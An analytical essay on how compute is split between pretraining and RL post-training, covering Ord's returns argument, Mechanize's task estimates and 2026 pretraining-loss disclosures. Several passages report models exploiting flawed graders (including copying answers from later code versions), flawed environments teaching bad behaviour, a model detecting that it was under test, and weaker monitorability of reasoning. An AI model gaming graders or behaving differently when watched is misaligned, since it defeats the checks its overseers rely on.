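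The value of an RL budget also depends on how the developer uses it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed budgets between generating attempts, learning from them and grading them. For a 3-billion-parameter model with simple rule-based grading, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of the compute for learning. When a second model graded the reasoning, the share fell to about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. The best runs under each type of grading scored between 0.698 and 0.714 on 500 standard maths questions. Sampling error alone is about 0.02, so the experiment can't show which division of the budget produces the better model.

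*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends covering more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and making more attempts at each problem as the number of steps grows. Shen and colleagues used eight attempts per puzzle at every budget, so their formula may understate what RL could achieve at the largest budgets.

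## Arguments over scaling further: Toby Ord on returns, Mechanize on tasks

In experiments so far, more reinforcement learning (RL) on a fixed set of tasks eventually stops helping. Two arguments from 2025 suggested that frontier developers would soon run into limits too. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued that RL gives poor returns, which developers could overlook only while RL was a small part of training costs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argued that developers had far too few tasks to use a pretraining-sized budget for RL. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments to AI developers.

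Neither argument rules out parity between post-training and pretraining compute. On Ord's figures, a developer interested only in benchmark scores should spend about a quarter of its training budget on RL, and a company with many customers could sensibly spend more. Mechanize's estimate of how many tasks are needed relies on two wrong numbers for DeepSeek-R1, but it is roughly right for parity in GPU-hours. By 2026 the largest developers could probably afford that many tasks, though good ones were hard to get.

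### Why the early increases were nearly free

If RL costs r times as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole training bill by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

Ord illustrates this with OpenAI's first two reasoning models. If RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase in RL raised the total training cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that multiplies it by 9.2.

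Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL training had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase in RL training would multiply that total by close to a million.

This argument is about money, so the relevant r is the one measured in GPU-hours. Ord's evidence that a company had reached parity is xAI's Grok 4 slide, which probably compared chip time and so is suitable here.

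### How much each increase buys

The cost would matter less if each tenfold increase in compute improved performance a lot. Ord estimates the benefit from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition against compute. Some show RL compute, and one shows inference compute, which the model uses to answer questions after training.

| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
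|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much. Ord rounds this up to 10,000, which fits the longer o3 chart better. Scaling inference adds about twice as many points per tenfold increase, so ten times as much RL compute raises the score about as much as making answers three times as long.

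Comparisons between finished models are consistent with this. o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3's with a similar reduction on tests of programming and graduate-level science. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute the model used, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

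Ord uses inference to compare RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord equates each tenfold increase in inference with a hundredfold increase in RL. Each whole-number GPT model used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before, so a similar gain from RL would take a million times as much RL compute. Grok 4 was trained in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, and scaling up from there would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of that size.

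The millionfold figure is the least reliable part of the argument. One of the two studies was about board games, and Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases, which magnifies small errors in the conversion from training to inference. If 100 times as much training were worth only 100 times as much inference, the figure would be 10,000.

### Longer answers cost money every time

Ord also argues that most of what RL adds comes from making longer answers useful. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model it probably came from, often called Sonnet 3.6. He estimated how much better the reasoning model did with answers of the same length, then how much it gained from writing longer ones.

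| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had attributed about half the gain to RL itself and half to longer thinking. It measured the benefit of RL by turning off the reasoning model's hidden thinking, but the model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the benefit credited to RL also came from length.

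A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for longer answers every time a customer asks a question. The answers in this comparison could be 30 times as long, and Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them.

This makes RL look better value, even past parity. Suppose a company at parity has spent T on training and expects to spend I on running the model over its lifetime. Increasing RL tenfold, from 0.5T to 5T, adds 4.5T. Getting the same improvement from answers three times as long adds 2I. RL is cheaper if I is more than 2.25 times T, which is plausible for a popular model. For the next tenfold increase to be cheaper, lifetime running costs would have to be more than 4.1 times the training bill, which by then is 5.5T.

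A developer also can't always choose longer answers instead. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) says that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 probably stopped improving once their answers were longer than those they had produced in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that point, though perhaps only in certain subjects. Tillman expects this to be easiest where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking. For those models, a developer can get more out of inference without running RL on equally long attempts, which strengthens Ord's view that inference will drive much of the progress.

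### How little a long attempt teaches

RL may have poor returns because it gives the model so little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares this with the information the model gets from pretraining. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, so for most of pretraining the model learns at most about 3 bits from each new token.

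In RL, a pass-or-fail grade teaches the model at most one bit, however long the attempt. The exact amount depends on the chance of success, p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This gives 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time. For attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For attempts of a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for tasks that take a person an hour or two, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

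By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit per rollout, they provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining V3 provided about 44 trillion bits. Per FLOP, pretraining provided 15,000 to 33,000 times as much information as the rollouts did. But those 660 kilobytes were enough to turn V3's base model into one that reasoned well, so the number of bits is a poor guide to their value.

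Ord allows for this, noting that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, whereas much internet text is not. Graders can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information. His best guess is that RL's inefficiency reduces the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. That fits the experiments in which RL on mathematics brought little improvement in coding or science.

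The information argument also doesn't by itself explain the flat curves in OpenAI's charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, its curve would shift right on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. Ord accepted this point when a reader raised it. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues.

Longer attempts could have that effect. The length of R1-Zero's rollouts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times as much compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. A developer could avoid some of this by limiting the length of attempts. The reader who raised the point guessed that RL needs one and a half to two times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's estimate is three times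 as many. On the reader's guess, a GPT-sized gain would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

### What the charts may miss

OpenAI's RL charts cover two models and one mathematics competition, and they come from a period when adding compute was much cheaper than writing new tasks. If OpenAI reused a limited set of tasks, some of the flattening may have occurred because the models had little left to learn from them. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers have more reason to buy new tasks too, and the slope could improve.

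Ord's breakdown for Claude also assumes that the model will always need long answers, but a developer can let a model think for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more directly. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, report that developers already use successful attempts in RL environments this way, often in mid-training. Some of the benefit Ord attributes to inference would then come from training. The change might not raise r, though, because a developer could count that training as part of pretraining.

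Another reply is that RL can teach skills that neither pretraining nor longer answers can. The evidence is mixed. RL seems mostly to have made the larger chess models' existing skills more reliable, but on BoxNet it helped a model solve problems it had missed even with many attempts. Pretraining also has little natural text from which to learn long tasks that use software tools. If customers mainly pay for such work, average benchmark scores understate RL's value.

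Ord concluded that inference was the only form of scaling left, because pretraining had stalled and the period of cheap RL scaling was nearly over. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appears to have used far more pretraining compute than GPT-5, has since weakened the claim that pretraining had stalled. Developers that find RL too expensive can also return to improving the base model.

### The best split on Ord's figures

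Ord's exchange rates can also be used to calculate what share of a training budget should go to RL. Suppose a model's score rises by a points for each tenfold increase in pretraining and by b points for each tenfold increase in RL, and that the two gains add together. For a fixed budget, the score is highest when RL's share is b/(a + b).

If 100 times as much pretraining is worth a million times as much RL, then a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL (a = 3b). The best share for RL is then 25%, or r = 0.33. Under the reader's milder guess, the best share is 33–40%. Equal compute for both stages is best only if a tenfold increase in either is worth the same.

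These shares stay the same for any budget, but that depends on the assumption that every tenfold increase brings the same gain. Pretraining scaling laws usually have errors falling as a power of compute. If both stages behave this way, so that the total error is A/P^α + B/R^β for pretraining compute P and RL compute R, the best ratio changes with the budget:

r ∝ P^((α − β)/(1 + β)).

If the two exponents differ, the best split shifts towards the stage whose errors fall more slowly as the budget increases, because that stage accounts for more and more of the remaining errors. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, r grows by about half for each tenfold increase in pretraining. Slow returns from RL could therefore be a reason to give it a growing share of compute. In the chess experiments, RL's best share did grow with the budget.

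Other considerations could outweigh this calculation. Even if 5% were the best share for skills that both stages can teach, a developer might put most of its compute into RL to teach skills that only RL can. Pretraining may also run short of text. 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, cites an Epoch AI forecast that developers could use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

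### Ten thousand years of tasks

RL has its own shortage, because people have to create most of its tasks. Barnett and colleagues estimated in June 2025 how many tasks it would take to spend as much compute on RL as on a frontier pretraining run. They measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them:

1. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break.
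2. R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. Matching a frontier pretraining run would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much.
4. With the same number of attempts per problem and passes through the data, that requires 6,000 years of tasks, which they round to 10,000.

They compare this to the work that went into a large piece of software, such as *Grand Theft Auto V*. But the six years are calculated as work around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, 6,000 years of continuous work is about 26,000 working years. The estimate covers the time to do the tasks, not the time to write them, which could be more or less.

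Both numbers for R1 are wrong. The 6 × 10²³ FLOP figure is Epoch AI's early estimate, which was 50 to 100 times too high. The 600,000 figure appears to be the number of worked solutions DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. R1-Zero's RL had 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, so it included at most 332,800 different problems, or 3.2 years of tasks.

With these corrections, matching 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take up to 150,000 to 320,000 years of tasks. Matching the pretraining run in GPU-hours would take only about 17,000 years of tasks, which is not far from Mechanize's figure. At 30% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 560 million H100-hours, 5,500 times as many as R1-Zero's RL. Two errors in Mechanize's estimate partly cancel, as in Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1-Zero.

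Mechanize had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a shortage of tasks would increase demand for its products. It proposed supplying the missing tasks through "replication training", in which a model rebuilds existing software from a specification and a grader compares its behaviour with the original. There is plenty of software to copy, and the grading is relatively objective. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are still hard to write and that people rarely need exact copies.

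### What parity would cost in tasks

In a second Mechanize essay, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the compute cost per task, which helps convert years of tasks into dollars. They multiplied the number of tokens in an attempt by the price per token and the number of attempts. They expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, one pass through a task costs $480.

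They took the 64 attempts from R1, but DeepSeek later reported 16 for R1-Zero. The number of passes is also uncertain. In Mechanize's 2026 podcast *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Erdil says that a typical run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because the model needs variety. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task.

The table combines these figures, assuming two passes, for a developer that wants to spend $245 million on RL, half of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost.

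| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per pass | Compute per task | Tasks needed | Price of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 64 | $960 | 0.26 million | $51–510 million |
| 500,000 | 16 | $240 | 1.0 million | $0.2–2.0 billion |
| 100,000 | 64 | $192 | 1.3 million | $0.26–2.6 billion |
| 100,000 | 16 | $48 | 5.1 million | $1.0–10 billion |

Matching pretraining compute is affordable if the tasks are long, but short tasks could cost far more than the compute. The true number of tasks may be higher, because $15 is a selling price and probably exceeds the cost of generating the tokens. It could also be lower, because the price doesn't cover the learning step and a developer can reuse tasks for later models. Erdil and colleagues assumed each task would be used five times across research and production runs.

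Some developers appear to have budgets of this size. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, which would buy 0.5 to 5 million tasks at the prices above. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 at about $19 billion, so $1 billion for tasks would be a small part of a leading developer's budget. 張 cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each frontier developer spends about $1 billion a year on human-made training data of all kinds. One supplier, Snorkel AI, increased its annualised revenue from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year.

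Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because compute spent on a cheap task is wasted. That has mostly not happened. The interviewees described $20,000 tasks as rare, and in the Mechanize podcast the company's own engineers say developers tend to buy cheaper environments in very large numbers.

### Supply and quality in 2026

Tasks are no longer scarce in absolute terms. Prime Intellect, which hosts open environments, offers about 365,000, including 198,000 in software engineering and 137,600 in search. That is more than the first row of the table requires. Kourabi and Patel count over 35 companies selling environments. Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. According to Barber and Denain, one copy can support hundreds of tasks, though a faithful replica of a complex product like Slack can cost around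 $300,000.

Software can also produce tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept those that made failing tests pass and met other checks, which left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Another project, SWE-smith, inserts new bugs into working programs, which yields many more tasks from the same code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

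A frontier model would learn little from many of these tasks. In the Mechanize podcast, Erdil says that tasks built from a public project's own tests worked a year earlier but no longer do, because models have become too good at following precise instructions. A developer therefore has to keep replacing its tasks as its models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, partly to show that the task is possible.

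Barber and Denain found that quality control was a harder problem than finding experts. Companies have to check that contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks, and that a model can't get a high score without doing the work. In coding tasks, for example, models have found the answer by looking at later versions of the same project. Fixing these flaws takes many rounds of testing. Exclusive tasks, which rivals can't also train on, cost four to five times as much.

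### Which limits could stop parity

Poor returns can't stop a developer from reaching parity, because RL on that scale only doubles the cost of training compared with pretraining alone. They could still make the RL a bad investment, depending on how much the developer spends on inference and how much it values skills that only RL can teach. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic evidently think the returns are good enough. Cursor went well past parity with Composer 2.5, and SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic now devote far more compute to post-training than to pretraining.

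A shortage of tasks wouldn't strictly prevent parity either, since a developer can repeat the tasks it has, but much of the extra compute would be wasted.

Flawed graders are a more serious obstacle. If a model learns to exploit them, more RL makes it worse at the real task, and the developer has to stop even if there is compute left. DeepSeek kept part of R1's RL short for this reason. Whether post-training compute can match pretraining therefore depends more on the supply of reliable graders than on the number of tasks.

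If a pretraining run uses ten times as much compute, post-training needs ten times as many tasks to match it, or attempts ten times as long. Longer attempts are probably easier to arrange than more tasks, but if each is graded only pass or fail, the model gets a tenth as much information per token.

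## OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures: pretraining loss and total compute

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about pretraining that developers usually keep secret. Both released their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model, before any RL, predicts text it hasn't seen. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

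OpenAI's figures suggest that its base models barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, so most of the progress in its products came from post-training. In 2026 its pretraining began to improve quickly again. But loss doesn't show how much compute a developer used, and Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP covers pretraining and post-training together, so neither disclosure gives r.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness abilities that come from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare progress by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For a test text of n tokens, it is

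L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. GPT-4o's loss is 0.904, so on average it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e^0.904, or 2.5, equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models are unlikely to have memorised because it is private. OpenAI staff had described this test before, in a conversation quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*. One of them joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's code repository.

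Pachocki's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years or so. The fit excludes an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732, which is lower than the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month.

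Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3.

This fits Kourabi and Patel's unsourced claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. The losses of GPT-4o and o1 are almost identical, at about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902. But two different models can have the same loss, so this doesn't prove that they share a base model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, have similar losses but divide text into tokens differently.

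That change of tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokeniser turns the same code into fewer tokens, each one carries more information and the loss rises. A tokeniser that used 5% fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.86 to about 0.904. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the increase could hide two years of improvement at the old rate. Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

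The test also covers only code, so a developer that pretrained on more code would probably lower this loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

### What a lower loss means for the ratio

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. That seems right, and it counts against Ord's earlier view that only inference was left to scale. But it doesn't imply that pretraining took a larger share of compute.

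A simple scaling law shows why. Suppose loss depends on pretraining compute C and on M, the efficiency of the developer's algorithms and data:

L = L_min + k × (M × C)^(−γ).

L_min is the lowest loss the model could reach, and k and γ are constants. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by the same amount as algorithms that are ten times as efficient. Even an outsider who knows the loss and the constants can work out only the product M × C.

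The effect on r depends on which explanation is correct. If a developer lowers its loss by using ten times as much pretraining compute and keeps post-training compute the same, r falls to a tenth of its previous value. If it lowers its loss through better algorithms, with compute unchanged, r stays the same. It could also use the better algorithms to reach its old loss with a tenth of the pretraining compute, which would raise r tenfold.

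OpenAI probably both increased pretraining compute and used it more efficiently. The number of chips it used for GPT-6 Astra suggests 15 to 28 times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4o's base. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

Progress in finished models has not accelerated as much as progress in base models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' disclosures, METR estimates that the decline in OpenAI's loss accelerated by four to ten times, but finds no comparable acceleration in a broad index of capabilities. Each reduction in loss may now improve a finished model less, or post-training may be contributing less than it did. The loss curve alone can't distinguish between these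 explanations.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss does not capture what RL adds. As evidence, he compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

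The index combines many benchmarks into one score by a method from educational testing, item response theory. In its usual form, a model with ability θ gets a fraction

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

of a benchmark right, where d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together gives each model an ability score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this works even if no model has taken every test.

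机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored 12 points below o3.

Anthropic's own models follow the same pattern:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
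|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, just as GPT-4.5 does compared with o3. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score rose almost five points while the loss barely changed, so post-training was evidently still adding a lot in 2026. Over the longer run, though, loss and ability improve together, and the November model has both the lowest loss and the highest score.

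The losses in the two tables can't be compared because each company tests on its own code. Anthropic's tokeniser also produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Only the shapes of the curves can be compared (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026), and Anthropic's curve seems to bend less than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell by about 0.031 a year until the internal model of November 2026, which is less than twice the earlier rate.

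The AECI scores are also hard to compare across companies, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them. Comparisons within one company are safer, but o1 and o3 write much longer answers than GPT-4o. Part of their advantage therefore comes from compute used to answer questions, although RL made the longer answers useful.

The scores also don't show how much compute the RL used. Anthropic could have gained Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra points with a small amount of RL on well-chosen tasks, much as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

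### Did Anthropic scale up RL later?

The timing of each company's progress may be a clue to when it scaled up RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to RL.

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist says that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause: Anthropic got large-scale RL for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

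If so, r at Anthropic would have risen sharply around late 2025. But Anthropic's pretraining also improved, and its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 by April 2026. Better base models and the coding agents could each explain some of the acceleration.

### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that some used far less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He later clarified that the figure includes post-training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

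This is much less than outsiders expected. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. If Grok 4's r was between 0.2 and 0.5 in FLOP, its RL took 0.8 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have used more compute on that RL run than Anthropic used for all of the training of most of its individual 2026 models.

The limit fixes the largest possible total and leaves the split open. If P is pretraining compute, then P × (1 + r) is below 10²⁶:

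| r in FLOP | Pretraining, at most | Post-training, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.7, as for Composer 2.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |

All three rows are possible. The last one would still give Claude's pretraining about 50% more compute than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

The limit is in FLOP, so it restricts spending less than it seems to. Suppose a model is at parity, with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each stage. At 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, pretraining costs about $93 million. If utilisation is a fifth as high during RL, RL costs about $460 million, and r is 5 when measured in GPU-hours. A model under the limit could therefore have fit Amodei's January 2025 forecast that companies would raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

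"Most" also refers to the number of models, and Anthropic releases small ones too, so the largest could all be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 is probably above that level too. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below it.

Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, partly from what Anthropic charges for them. The disclosure led him to a smaller model, with about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each:

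6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would leave at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training, so r could be no higher than 0.37. But this isn't independent evidence of a low r, because Nesov was looking for a pretraining run that would fit under the limit. A smaller pretraining run with more RL would fit just as well.

He also suspects that both companies keep pretraining existing base models between releases, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos's base model. If it did, Opus 4.8's total compute depends on whether Anthropic counts any of the compute used to train Mythos. The same problem arises with other teacher models.

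According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, which he writes has dominated recent gains. He adds that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still matter a great deal, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. His account fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training takes most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, since that estimate covers everything the companies run.

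Applying the limit to other developers would be a mistake. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures. Anthropic has also advised governments to lower their regulatory compute thresholds.

### The dispute over limiting pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve to support a proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim, that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

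He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. At METR's fitted rate, OpenAI's November internal model would be less than three months of progress away from 0.70.

Pretraining loss has some advantages as the quantity to limit. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before starting RL. Kaplan accepts that it is an excellent research tool. He objects that it misses progress from RL, that developers can manipulate it, and that a limit on it could make AI development more dangerous.

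The first objection follows from the tables. A limit just below o3's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

机器之心 reports that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse in several ways without weakening the finished model. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the test format drift away from the training data. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a worse number would do the developer almost no harm. But the developer would have to make a worse product or lie to lower a model's score on a capability index.

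The last objection is the most relevant to the post-training ratio. Kaplan expects developers who can't lower their pretraining loss to apply very intensive RL to smaller, cheaper base models. Lorica (2026) identifies the same incentive in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and adds that developers could use the time to find better ways to train.

If algorithms became three times as efficient while the limit on pretraining loss stayed in place, a developer could reach the permitted loss with a third of the pretraining compute. This would triple r if RL compute stayed the same. Moving the saved compute into RL would raise r further. A developer that started with one unit of compute for each stage would end up with a third of a unit for pretraining and one and two-thirds for RL, so r would be 5.

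Kaplan thinks this would be riskier because flaws in RL environments can teach a model bad behaviour, which intensive training then reinforces. Anthropic runs thousands of environments and, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also compares four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, 2.67. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. The comparison suggests that better base models learn good behaviour more readily. It doesn't test whether more RL on the same base model makes behaviour worse, which his warning depends on.

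Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining has a risk too. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for people to monitor. Kaplan replies that stronger pretraining also produces stronger monitoring models, and he considers unrestricted RL on a capped base model more dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours a limit on pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider a simple version in which no developer trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing AI.

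They largely accept Kaplan's point about RL. They find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They think this makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful. Once developers had accepted one standard, they could add restrictions on post-training.

Larsen and colleagues also agree that developers could cheat. In their extreme example, a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They would have outside auditors read the training code and try to elicit any hidden abilities. They worry more about overhang, meaning that developers would keep discovering better algorithms during the pause and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended. Allowing post-training to continue reduces this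 risk somewhat, because fewer improvements go unused.

In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the base model largely set a ceiling on how far post-training could go. If language models behave the same way, a limit on pretraining loss would eventually slow RL too, and Kaplan's warning would apply mainly to the period before developers reached that ceiling. Nobody has measured where the ceiling lies for a frontier model, and it could well be above the level at which an AI can take over AI research.

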